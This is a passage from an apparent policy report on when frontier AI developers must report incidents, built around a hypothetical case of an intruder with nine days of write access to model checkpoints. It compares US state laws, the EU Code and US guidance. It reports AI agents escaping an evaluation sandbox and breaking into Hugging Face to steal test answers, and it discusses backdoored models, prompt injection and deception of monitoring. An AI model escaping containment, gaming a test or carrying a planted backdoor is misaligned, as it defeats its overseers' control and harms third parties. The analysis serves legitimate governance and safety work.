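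Check Point could do this work only because Cohere had kept the exact sequence of text and Alibaba had published the weights. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends recording the full sequence of prompts and answers and the model version at the start, before one explanation becomes the official account. This is urgent because models choose their words partly at random and may not repeat the same behaviour when given the same request. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, notes that this makes the root cause harder to find.

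The developer in the nine-day case has the weights but no suspicious conversation to replay.

### No evidence of tampering, and evidence of no tampering

A developer can truthfully write "we found no evidence of tampering" whether it checked every file against hashes from before the intrusion or searched logs that no longer cover the period. Only the first check provides evidence that no one tampered with the model, because it would probably have found a mismatch if someone had.

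Finding no change is strong evidence against tampering only if the search would probably have found one. Suppose the chance that an intruder altered a checkpoint is 10% before anyone looks, and that complete logs would show such a change 95% of the time. If investigators read the complete logs and find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%. If the logs for those nine days have expired, the search could not have found anything and the chance remains 10%.

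Hugging Face's first notice used different wording for its public models and its software supply chain. Evidence of no tampering always applies to a particular object and period. If a file's hash matches one recorded before an intrusion, that is excellent evidence that nobody has changed the file since then, but not evidence about the data that went into the model earlier.

Weak results about different things do not necessarily add up to a strong one. In the nine-day case, an altered model could easily have matched the late hash, passed the tests and caused no complaints.

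### Which records would have settled the nine-day case

The most useful missing record is a list of checkpoint hashes. If the training program saved a checkpoint every hour, it produced 216 in nine days, and their hashes would fit in less than seven kilobytes. If the developer had stored that list on a system the intruder couldn't reach, and checked each file against it whenever anyone loaded one, it could have found out whether it had ever used an altered checkpoint. A mismatch with no innocent explanation would have confirmed tampering, even if nobody could work out what the change did.

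The storage system's own log of changes would have been nearly as good. It would show whether anyone had used the stolen access to write to files or only to read them. If nobody had used it to write, there would be no altered files to look for. But the log would have to have been kept for at least eight months.

The record of which checkpoints the developer loaded might rule out tampering through the exposed files. If the developer never restarted the released model's training run from an exposed file, and didn't release one of those files directly, the intruder could not have changed the model by writing to them. This record may still exist, because researchers use training histories to plan later models and often keep them much longer than security staff keep access logs.

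Other evidence may survive by accident. A backup may contain a checkpoint from the right week, a researcher may have copied one for an experiment, or a cloud provider may have kept its own access records for longer than the developer did. Training logs may show a jump in the model's error rate after a restart, although a small change to the weights might not cause one. The developer should search for this evidence before its normal deletion schedule removes it, and before spending millions of dollars to repeat part of the training run.

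If the developer finds none of them, it will probably never learn whether the intruder altered the model. It can still restrict or withdraw the model. The AI Safety Institute describes a system in this position as controllable but not observable, and warns that organisations that can't identify a cause tend to take excessive countermeasures. This developer might, for example, retire a model that the intruder had not altered.

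## What AI incident rules require today

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI requires the developer in the nine-day case to report the intrusion. Even proof of tampering would not normally require a report unless the altered model had already injured someone. The European Union's rules come closer to covering the case, but lawyers could argue either way about whether they apply.

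### Three state laws with one definition

California enacted the first of these laws, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about every "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

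- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades human control.
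- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first item covers tampering, but an intruder who alters a model has not caused a reportable incident until someone is hurt. Legislators narrowed the bill late in its passage to satisfy opponents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes, which included limiting certain kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

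A single injury is enough for the first and third items, but financial loss alone is not. If a backdoored coding model let thieves take $900 million from banks without injuring anyone, neither item would apply, and the loss would be too small for the second.

The fourth item doesn't require harm, and it applies no matter who made the model deceptive. A model with a planted secret loyalty might therefore qualify if it lied to its developer's monitoring system. However, the model must have already used the deception, so a backdoor that is still dormant doesn't qualify, and the developer must have noticed the deception.

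SB 53's rules on prevention address tampering before anyone is hurt. They require a large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer". But the developer doesn't have to tell the state when an intruder gets past those protections and nobody is injured.

New York and Illinois have since adopted the same four-part definition. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026.

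| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| When altered weights are reportable | If death or bodily injury results | The same | The same |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| The time runs from | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
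| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York |

The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives no later start date for incident reports. Its January 1, 2028 date applies to the published frameworks and yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, is easy to misread on this point because it lists incident reporting in a sentence that begins with the 2028 date. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, also gives the 2027 effective date.

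### Discovery, determination and reasonable belief

SB 53 does not define what it means to discover an incident. In an incident of the first kind, an intruder reached the weights, someone was injured, and the intrusion led to the injury. A developer could argue that it has discovered the incident only once it knows all three facts.

New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. The text the state legislature adopted in 2026 does not specify which applies if the dates differ. The earlier date makes more sense, because the second starting point would be pointless if a developer could always wait for its own determination. Illinois avoids the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

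A clock based on reasonable belief depends on what a developer has learned, whatever it has concluded. The difference can amount to several weeks, as an invented example shows:

| Date in 2027 | What the developer learns | Effect on its duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | An intruder had write access to a model's weights | None in any of the three states |
| March 10 | A patient was injured after the model recommended a wrong dose | Possibly a reasonable belief in New York and Illinois, with a report due on March 13 |
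| March 20 | A log shows that the intruder changed the weights | Probably a reasonable belief, with a report due on March 23 |
| April 5 | Investigators trace the wrong dose to the change | Discovery in California on the strictest reading, with a report due on April 20 |

If the logs have expired and nobody can find the change by examining the model, the developer learns nothing after March 10. Under the strictest reading of California's law, it never has to report. In New York and Illinois, the duty to report depends on whether an intrusion and a bad answer together support a reasonable belief that the intrusion caused the answer. Models sometimes recommend wrong doses even when nobody has tampered with them, so one case would probably not be enough, but several injuries with the same unusual feature might be.

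All three states also set a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that learns that a critical safety incident may be about to kill or seriously injure someone has 24 hours to warn the police or another suitable authority. The event must already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Read literally, the deadline therefore does not cover an altered model that is about to injure someone for the first time, but a developer would be very unwise to rely on that reading.

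The reports can be short. Each state asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers may file an amended report if they learn more.

### The broader definition that New York repealed

New York's original law covered much more. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) required large developers to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning that it had occurred, or of learning facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had. Two categories of incident are close to the nine-day case. One included theft of a frontier model's weights and unauthorised access to them. The other was the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit who can modify a model.

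An event counted as an incident if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one was hurt. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalties were ten times higher, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In 2026 the legislature repealed this text and adopted California's definition.

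The nine-day case would clearly have met the first part of the old definition, since an intruder had access to the developer's weights. The developer could have disputed the second part by pointing out that it had no evidence of any change. The state could have replied that nine days of write access to a frontier model is itself evidence of increased risk. That argument would have been stronger if the intruder was skilled and the model could cause harm on that scale. The old definition therefore left room for dispute about the risk, which a developer can assess without finding the backdoor.

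### Other ways a state might find out

Other duties in the state laws could also reveal an exposure. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. If it trained the new model from exposed checkpoints, an honest assessment would have to cover the intrusion. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

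All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that knew about the nine days and then claimed publicly that its weights had been secure throughout would take a serious legal risk. It could still avoid the subject in many of its public statements.

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers follow their own frameworks, including the part on protecting weights. The auditors can see all the records they reasonably need, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Employees may also provide information. SB 53 protects certain staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has no duty to report anything.

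These routes are slow, and a customer might use an altered model for a year before any of them produced a warning.

### Europe counts access as exfiltration

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. In practice, these are the companies behind the most capable models on the European market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

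Article 55 of the European Union's Act requires these providers to report relevant information about serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Under Article 3, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is broader than the American one, since it includes property damage well below $1 billion, but it still requires harm. Under the Act's Recital 115, which explains the duty, providers should also protect their models against cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft, but a failure of that protection is not on the Article 3 list.

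The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further by setting deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Providers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

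The breaches with a five-day deadline include the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor, which is broader than the usual sense of copying the weights and taking them away. The intruder in the nine-day case had access to the stored checkpoints, so on the Code's wording this was exfiltration even if the intruder never copied a file. The definition also doesn't require the intruder to have changed the weights, so the developer would not need to find a backdoor before reporting.

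The same wording would miss some kinds of tampering, such as planting poisoned text on the public internet, because the attacker would never have touched the developer's storage. The Code mentions tampering with training data only in its security measures, which call for signatories to check their data for signs of tampering.

A developer that didn't want to report could make two objections. First, under the glossary, any definition in the AI Act takes priority, and the Act defines "serious incident" by its harm. Nobody has yet been harmed in the nine-day case. Second, the five-day deadline applies when a model's involvement leads to a breach, but here the model was the target. The second objection is weaker because the Code's own example includes an outsider's access to weights, where the model is always the target.

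The Code also lowers the certainty required. A signatory must report if it can establish, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", a causal link between its model and the breach. This standard doesn't settle whether a breach without any further harm counts as a serious incident.

Official guidance has not resolved this. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on incidents covers only high-risk systems under Article 73 and does not address Article 55. On November 4, 2025, the Commission did publish a form for Article 55 reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The form follows the Code's list of report contents.

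Signatories have a second duty that fits the nine-day case better. Each must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the company considers a model's risks acceptable, and must update it if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The examples include a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. That may be the wrong label here, because a developer that can't rule out a backdoor doesn't know whether a serious incident will follow. But the list of examples is not complete, and the explanation presumably relies on the company having tested the model it thinks it trained, which an intruder's nine days of write access casts doubt on.

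The developer would therefore probably have to update its Model Report, even without an injury or proof of tampering. The AI Office would receive the update within five business days of the developer approving it. But the developer only has to complete the update in a "reasonable amount of time", so the AI Office might not receive it for weeks.

Under the Code, providers with incomplete knowledge of an incident must still report what they know without delay and record what is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. An incident counts as resolved when the provider has taken corrective measures, including steps to assess and reduce the remaining risk, even if it has not found the cause. The final report should still include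 a root cause analysis to the best of the provider's knowledge.

In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories acknowledge that important information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident, so they must start keeping records beforehand. They also agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission could begin to enforce them a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. A company that has not signed the Code can show in another way that it complies with the Act, and it would find it easier to argue that the nine-day case is not a serious incident.

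### A backdoored model acts on instructions

The US federal government has taken a voluntary approach. The White House's AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident response procedures, with the standards institute NIST leading the work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented NIST's early thinking in May 2026. The last three practices in the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

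State law could make federal guidance binding on some developers. California and New York may each designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to their own. A developer can then choose to follow those standards instead of the state's reporting rules, but it violates state law if it fails to meet them. Illinois has a similar arrangement, limited to federal rules that also require independent audits.

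The October guidance mainly covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile party directed the agent to act. According to a footnote, actions by an intentionally backdoored model count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same applies to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

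A second footnote explains this by distinguishing control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. The distinction is usually useful, because an operator whose agent misbehaved on its own needs to examine the agent's training and limits, while one whose agent obeyed an intruder needs to find the intruder. But a tampered model is first a target and later a source, and the person who sees it misbehave may not know about the tampering.

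Suppose a bank's AI agent sends a confidential file to an outside server, and nobody at the bank asked it to.

| Possible explanation | Did anyone instruct the agent? | Type of incident |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picked up a bad habit in training | No | Control incident |
| A web page the agent read contained hidden instructions | Yes, the attacker who wrote them | Cybersecurity incident |
| An intruder planted a backdoor in the model | Yes, the intruder | Cybersecurity incident |

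The bank sees the same upload in every case. It may be able to check for the second explanation by reading what the agent read, but it can't distinguish the first from the third if the backdoor is undetectable. The Qwen upload that Cohere reported in October 2026 was a real example. If the upload was a leftover from training, it would count as a type of control incident, or as a near miss because the sandbox stopped it. If someone planted the behaviour, the guidance would treat the upload as instructed.

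Classifying the event too early could misdirect the investigation. A company that assumes a control incident may retrain the model and never look for an intruder, and the logs of the intruder's access may expire in the meantime. If it assumes an intrusion instead, it may change its passwords and put the same badly trained model back into service. It is safer to treat the event as possibly both until the evidence rules one out. The bank has had an incident under either explanation, so it doesn't need to settle the cause before telling anyone.

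In the nine-day case, no agent has done anything unusual, so there has been no control incident. A strict reading of the footnote suggests there has been no near miss either, because anything a backdoor later made the model do would count as instructed. The case does fit the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident that the agencies quote, because the intruder jeopardized the integrity of the weights. That definition does not by itself require anyone to report.

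### The Hugging Face breach under the same rules

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how a serious event can fall below a reporting threshold even when investigators have plenty of evidence. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and put the models in a sandbox without internet access. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model used a previously unknown software flaw to escape, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

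Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared these events with the definition that the three states share. Three of its four categories require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. That left deception by a model, which has several conditions:

- Deceptive techniques against the developer. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried every available way to finish the task. Public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
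- Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour. This condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to see whether its models would attack a real company.
- A demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet, since the financial damage was limited and nobody was physically hurt.

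They concluded that OpenAI might well have had no legal duty to disclose the breach. Only California's law was in force at the time, so New York's and Illinois's laws could not have required a report. Hugging Face, the victim, would have had a duty under these laws only if it was a frontier developer and the incident involved one of its own frontier models.

SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack and evading a developer's control among the types of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. The agents did both, but the damage was not on a catastrophic scale. A regulator could still reasonably argue that agents able to break out of a sandbox and into another company's systems had demonstrated an increased risk of something much worse. OpenAI could reply that every more capable model increases that risk to some extent, and the law does not define how much of an increase is material.

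The breach fits the other rules better. It would clearly be a control incident under the October guidance, which the agencies published about three months after the breach. The EU's Code covers cyberattacks that a signatory's model causes, and OpenAI has signed it, so the five-day deadline is arguably relevant. As in the nine-day case, it is unclear whether a breach that causes none of the harms listed in Article 3 is a serious incident.

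Arnold and Llerena also point out that a developer often can't tell whether an event involved deception or increased the risk to the public until somebody has investigated it, yet an incident report is supposed to help start that investigation. They therefore propose reporting on broader grounds.

### The nine-day case under each set of rules

The table is for a developer that is large enough for all of these rules to apply, sells its model in the EU and has signed the Code.

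| Rules | Must the developer report? | Reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | Nobody has died or suffered an injury | Discovering that the intrusion led to an injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | No | Same definition | Facts that support a reasonable belief that it led to an injury |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | No | Same definition | The same facts as in New York |
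| New York's repealed 2025 text | Arguably, within 72 hours | Unauthorised access counted if it gave evidence of increased risk | Evidence of the intruder's skill or aims |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably not | No harm of a listed kind | Serious harm to health, property, infrastructure, the environment or rights |
| EU Code, incident report | Arguably, within five days | Access to stored weights counts as exfiltration, but the Act's definition has priority | A ruling or guidance on breaches without further harm |
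| EU Code, Model Report update | Probably, within a reasonable time | The exposure undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | Matching hashes from before the intrusion |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | The model is not automatically a high-risk system, and there is no known harm | Use in a high-risk system, followed by serious harm |
| US guidance on control incidents | No, and the guidance is voluntary | No agent has acted without instructions | An unexplained action by the model |

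These deadlines start when the developer learns the relevant facts, and it has only just learned of the intrusion, so the eight-month delay doesn't put it in breach of any of them. If the Code's five-day deadline applies, it started when the developer found out that someone had reached the weights.

Better detection would make little difference to when the American laws require a report. Suppose the developer found an old list of hashes, compared it with the exposed checkpoints and proved that the intruder had altered the released model. None of the three state laws would require the developer to report this until someone was injured, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth category describes. The state could learn of a confirmed backdoor in a widely used model only through a voluntary report from the developer or one of the slower routes.

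Once someone has been injured, the main obstacle to reporting is that the intrusion may leave no trace, because even a reasonable belief needs some facts that point to an intrusion rather than an ordinary mistake by the model.

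## How much suspicion should be enough

A legislature that wants cases like the nine-day one reported has to decide how much a developer must know before it has to report. Requiring proof will exclude every backdoor that nobody can find, while requiring very little evidence will bring regulators many reports of break-ins that did no damage. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out of its limits, and that governments are demanding change.

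### Five places to put the threshold

| Threshold | The duty begins when | In the nine-day case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Someone has suffered an injury or a loss | No duty yet |
| Confirmed tampering | Investigators can show the change | Probably never |
| Reasonable belief | The known facts would lead a sensible person to believe that tampering occurred | Probably never, unless new facts appear |
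| Exposure | The developer learns that an unauthorised person could have altered the model | On the day it learns of the nine days |
| Near misses and periodic reports | Something nearly goes wrong, or a fixed date arrives | At the latest, in the next scheduled report |

A harm threshold produces few reports, and each one concerns something the public cares about. Outsiders can often see an injury, so a developer can't easily hide it. The developer is also a victim of the break-in, which is some reason to let it repair the damage undisturbed if nobody else has been harmed. But such reports arrive late and may contain little new information. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a law limited to deaths and massive damage, the government mostly receives information it would have learned anyway.

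Waiting for confirmed tampering avoids false reports, which can drive customers away from a sound model and teach readers to ignore the next warning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has similar worries, although it does not ask for proof. Its 2026 presentation to a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, recommends defining incident reporting precisely and warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis.

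New York and Illinois use a reasonable belief test, so the duty to report can apply before there is proof, and a developer can't delay it by declining to reach a conclusion. The test's scope depends on what the developer has to believe. Few people would say they believe something they think has a one-in-ten chance of being true, so a duty based on belief in tampering would leave out the nine-day case. A duty based on belief in an intrusion would include it, but that is in effect an exposure threshold.

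Exposure is in one respect the most precise of the five, because the developer can establish it without examining the model. Two lawyers would probably agree on whether an intruder's account had write permission, even if they disagreed about whether the event "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Near-miss reporting is meant to reveal patterns. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. Periodic reports don't need an event to trigger them. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which argues that a fixed schedule saves work and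 removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a release. But if reports are due every three months, customers could keep using a suspect model for most of that time without being warned.

A law can use more than one of these thresholds. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on reporting in other fields to support a mixed system. A developer might have to report serious exposures within days and list minor ones in a quarterly summary.

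### Rules that other fields already use

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries but leaves out incidents in which outsiders compromise a model. People who protect records and secret keys offer closer precedents, because they often know that someone had access but not what that person did.

Under the breach notification rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), American hospitals and health insurers must treat impermissible access to unsecured patient records as a breach unless they demonstrate a "low probability that the protected health information has been compromised". In assessing that probability, they must consider at least four things: how sensitive the records were, who used or received them, whether that person actually acquired or viewed them, and how far the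 risk has since been reduced. They must notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it.

The US health department adopted this presumption in 2013. Its earlier rule required notice only if a breach posed a significant risk of harm to the patient. The department came to think that some organisations were interpreting this as a much higher threshold than it had intended, so it moved the burden of proof onto them.

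A similar rule for AI models would cover the nine-day case, because the developer knows an intruder had access and can't show that the intruder left the weights alone. A clean test would slightly strengthen its argument for not reporting, and a hash from before the intrusion would help much more. Without the old hash or the logs, it would have to report.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to require stronger evidence. As adopted in 2016, it gives a company 72 hours to notify the authorities after it becomes "aware" of a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed 96 hours, and only for breaches likely to cause a high risk.) The European Data Protection Board, which publishes guidance on the regulation, considers a company aware once it has a "reasonable degree of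 certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may first investigate for a short period, during which the 72 hours don't run.

However, the company needs to be certain only that a breach occurred, which is fairly easy to establish because the regulation counts loss of data and unauthorised access as breaches, along with alteration. One of the Board's examples is a lost USB stick holding unencrypted personal data. The company may never learn whether a stranger read the files, but it must still notify the authorities, and its 72 hours start when it realises the stick is gone. The developer in the nine-day case is in much the same position as the company that lost the stick.

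Under the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, the deadline for reporting a substantial cyber incident starts running when the company reasonably believes that the incident has occurred. The company then has 72 hours to report it, while the deadline for reporting a ransom payment is 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies don't have to comply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed its September target and sent the rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). The rule was still waiting for review there on November 10, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

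In its 2024 draft of the rule, CISA expected a company to need hours, not days, of preliminary analysis to reach a reasonable belief. Under the draft, unauthorised access was reportable by itself if the intruder came in through a cloud provider, another outside host or a compromised supplier, but a direct break-in also had to cause an effect such as a substantial loss of integrity or confidentiality. The nine-day case could therefore be clearly reportable or open to argument depending on the intruder's route, even though the route makes no difference to the people who use the model. The final rule may treat this differently, and Paubox describes its scope as still open.

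The closest precedent is the treatment of cryptographic keys. Copying a secret key doesn't change it, so examining the key can't show whether someone has copied it. The CA/Browser Forum, which writes the rules for the certificates that secure websites, avoids this problem by defining a private key as compromised if an unauthorised person has had access to it. A website owner who merely suspects a compromise must promptly ask the issuer to revoke the certificate, and an issuer that obtains evidence of a compromise must revoke it within 24 hours.

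The US government has a similar practice for the keys and equipment that protect its secret communications. Holders must report any event that could jeopardise this material. Officials then evaluate the report and can find that there was a compromise, that there was none, or that "compromise cannot be ruled out". The last finding would describe the nine-day case exactly, but the three state laws on frontier AI have no equivalent.

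Strict rules are easier to accept for keys because a key is easy to replace, while replacing a frontier model could take months. That is a good reason to be slower to withdraw a model than to revoke a key, but a weak reason to delay a report, because the developer can report an exposure while the model stays in service.

### Proposals to lower the threshold for AI

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) in July 2026, would require developers to report the theft of a model or loss of control over one even if nobody has been harmed. Beyond that, they would base the duty to report on which information is most likely to change how the government and the public understand the risks. They suggest including events that demonstrate security failures, and nine days of unauthorised write access would surely qualify.

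Arnold and Llerena also think the state laws can reasonably cover many kinds of event because they ask for little more than a date and a short description. Legislators could keep the narrow categories for more demanding disclosures. If a full report would interfere with repairs, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details after resolving the incident. This would answer part of FMF's concern about deadlines, since a simple notice requires little analysis.

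Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. Kara notes that Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, although OpenAI notified the EU authorities.

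Both proposals mainly address models that misbehave on their own. A legislature adopting either one would be wise to mention tampering explicitly, because a developer could otherwise argue that a model with nothing visibly wrong has not had an incident or a near miss.

An earlier proposal, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), fits tampering better. It would have each developer write a "national security case", a set of claims about why its model is not a threat. Any event that weakens a claim would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. If the case includes a claim that nobody has tampered with the weights, the intruder's nine days of access weaken that claim whether or not the intruder changed anything.

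Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says this definition leaves little room between missing threats and raising unnecessary alarms. It adds that a complicated definition is also dangerous, because an attacker can do more damage while staff work out whether an event counts. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* similarly proposes escalating the exfiltration of a model's weights before anyone has confirmed harm, because there is little time to intervene.

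### The argument for reporting exposure

The argument for an exposure threshold has three premises:

1. Examining a model often can't settle whether an intruder altered it.
2. A developer can often establish that an intruder had access.
3. A late warning costs much more than an early one.

If all three are true, the developer should report when it can establish access, because it may never learn anything more.

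**Examining a model often can't show whether someone tampered with it.** The exception is a file that still matches a hash taken before the intrusion, and the law could excuse a developer from reporting an exposure that involved only such files. Tests for hidden behaviour will probably improve, but customers have to decide now whether to rely on the model.

Access to a model leaves more evidence than alteration, but a developer still needs records to establish that access occurred. The most serious objection is that the duty to report could reward carelessness, because a developer that keeps few logs and never looks for intruders may not learn of any exposure.

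Part of the answer is a presumption like HIPAA's. Once a developer knows about an intruder, it would have to report the incident unless it could show that the intruder left the model alone, which it can't do without logs. If only confirmed tampering had to be reported, the same missing logs would free the developer from the duty altogether. An exposure threshold with a presumption therefore gives companies a better reason to keep records.

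The presumption doesn't help when a developer never discovers the intruder, so the law also needs minimum standards for keeping records and looking for intruders. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a company gains by doing risk assessments badly or skipping them if only an assessment can create a duty to report and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments.

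HIPAA also treats a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence, even if it found out later. This matters in cases like one from July 2026, when one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October, and that the police criticised a delay of about two months. A deadline that ran from actual discovery would ignore most of that delay, but under a diligence rule a regulator could ask whether Anthropic should have noticed in July.

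**Late warnings leave customers with more work to check.** Suppose a customer has a coding model write 10,000 lines of software a week. Eight months after the intrusion, the customer has about 350,000 suspect lines, and it adds 10,000 more for each week the developer waits to warn it. An early warning also lets other developers look for the same intruder while their logs still exist.

A regulator that receives too many early warnings may stop reading them carefully, but there are few enough frontier developers to keep the volume manageable. If there were 30 of them and each had ten reportable exposures a year, the regulator would receive 300 reports, or slightly more than one per working day. By comparison, CISA planned for about 210,000 reports under CIRCIA by 2033.

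The figure of 300 depends on a sensible definition of exposure. A large company may find thousands of badly set permissions a year, most of which nobody used. The duty could apply only when an unauthorised person had a working means of changing the weights, training data or training software of a model that people use or that the developer is building on. The rest could go into a periodic summary.

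Duplicate reports are a separate problem. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rules to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). A new reporting duty for AI developers would need the same attention.

Developers may also fear that a report will be used against them. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. An exposure report is less damaging than an admission that the company sold a backdoored model, but it still reveals that an intruder got in.

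Congress anticipated this problem in CIRCIA, which bars courts from admitting the reports as evidence and regulators from basing enforcement on information obtained solely through them. Authorities can still investigate the underlying facts by other means. Similarly, if a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA's confidential system within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally doesn't impose a penalty.

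GovAI recommends pilot schemes of this kind, known as safe harbours, to encourage candid and early reports. The software company Emergent reports, in *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, that a White House task force advised federal agencies in November 2026 to limit AI companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they report critical incidents. This advice would not stop a customer from suing. A safe harbour also should not excuse the poor security that let the intruder in, because a careless company could then escape the consequences by reporting the incident.

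### When a report is worth its cost

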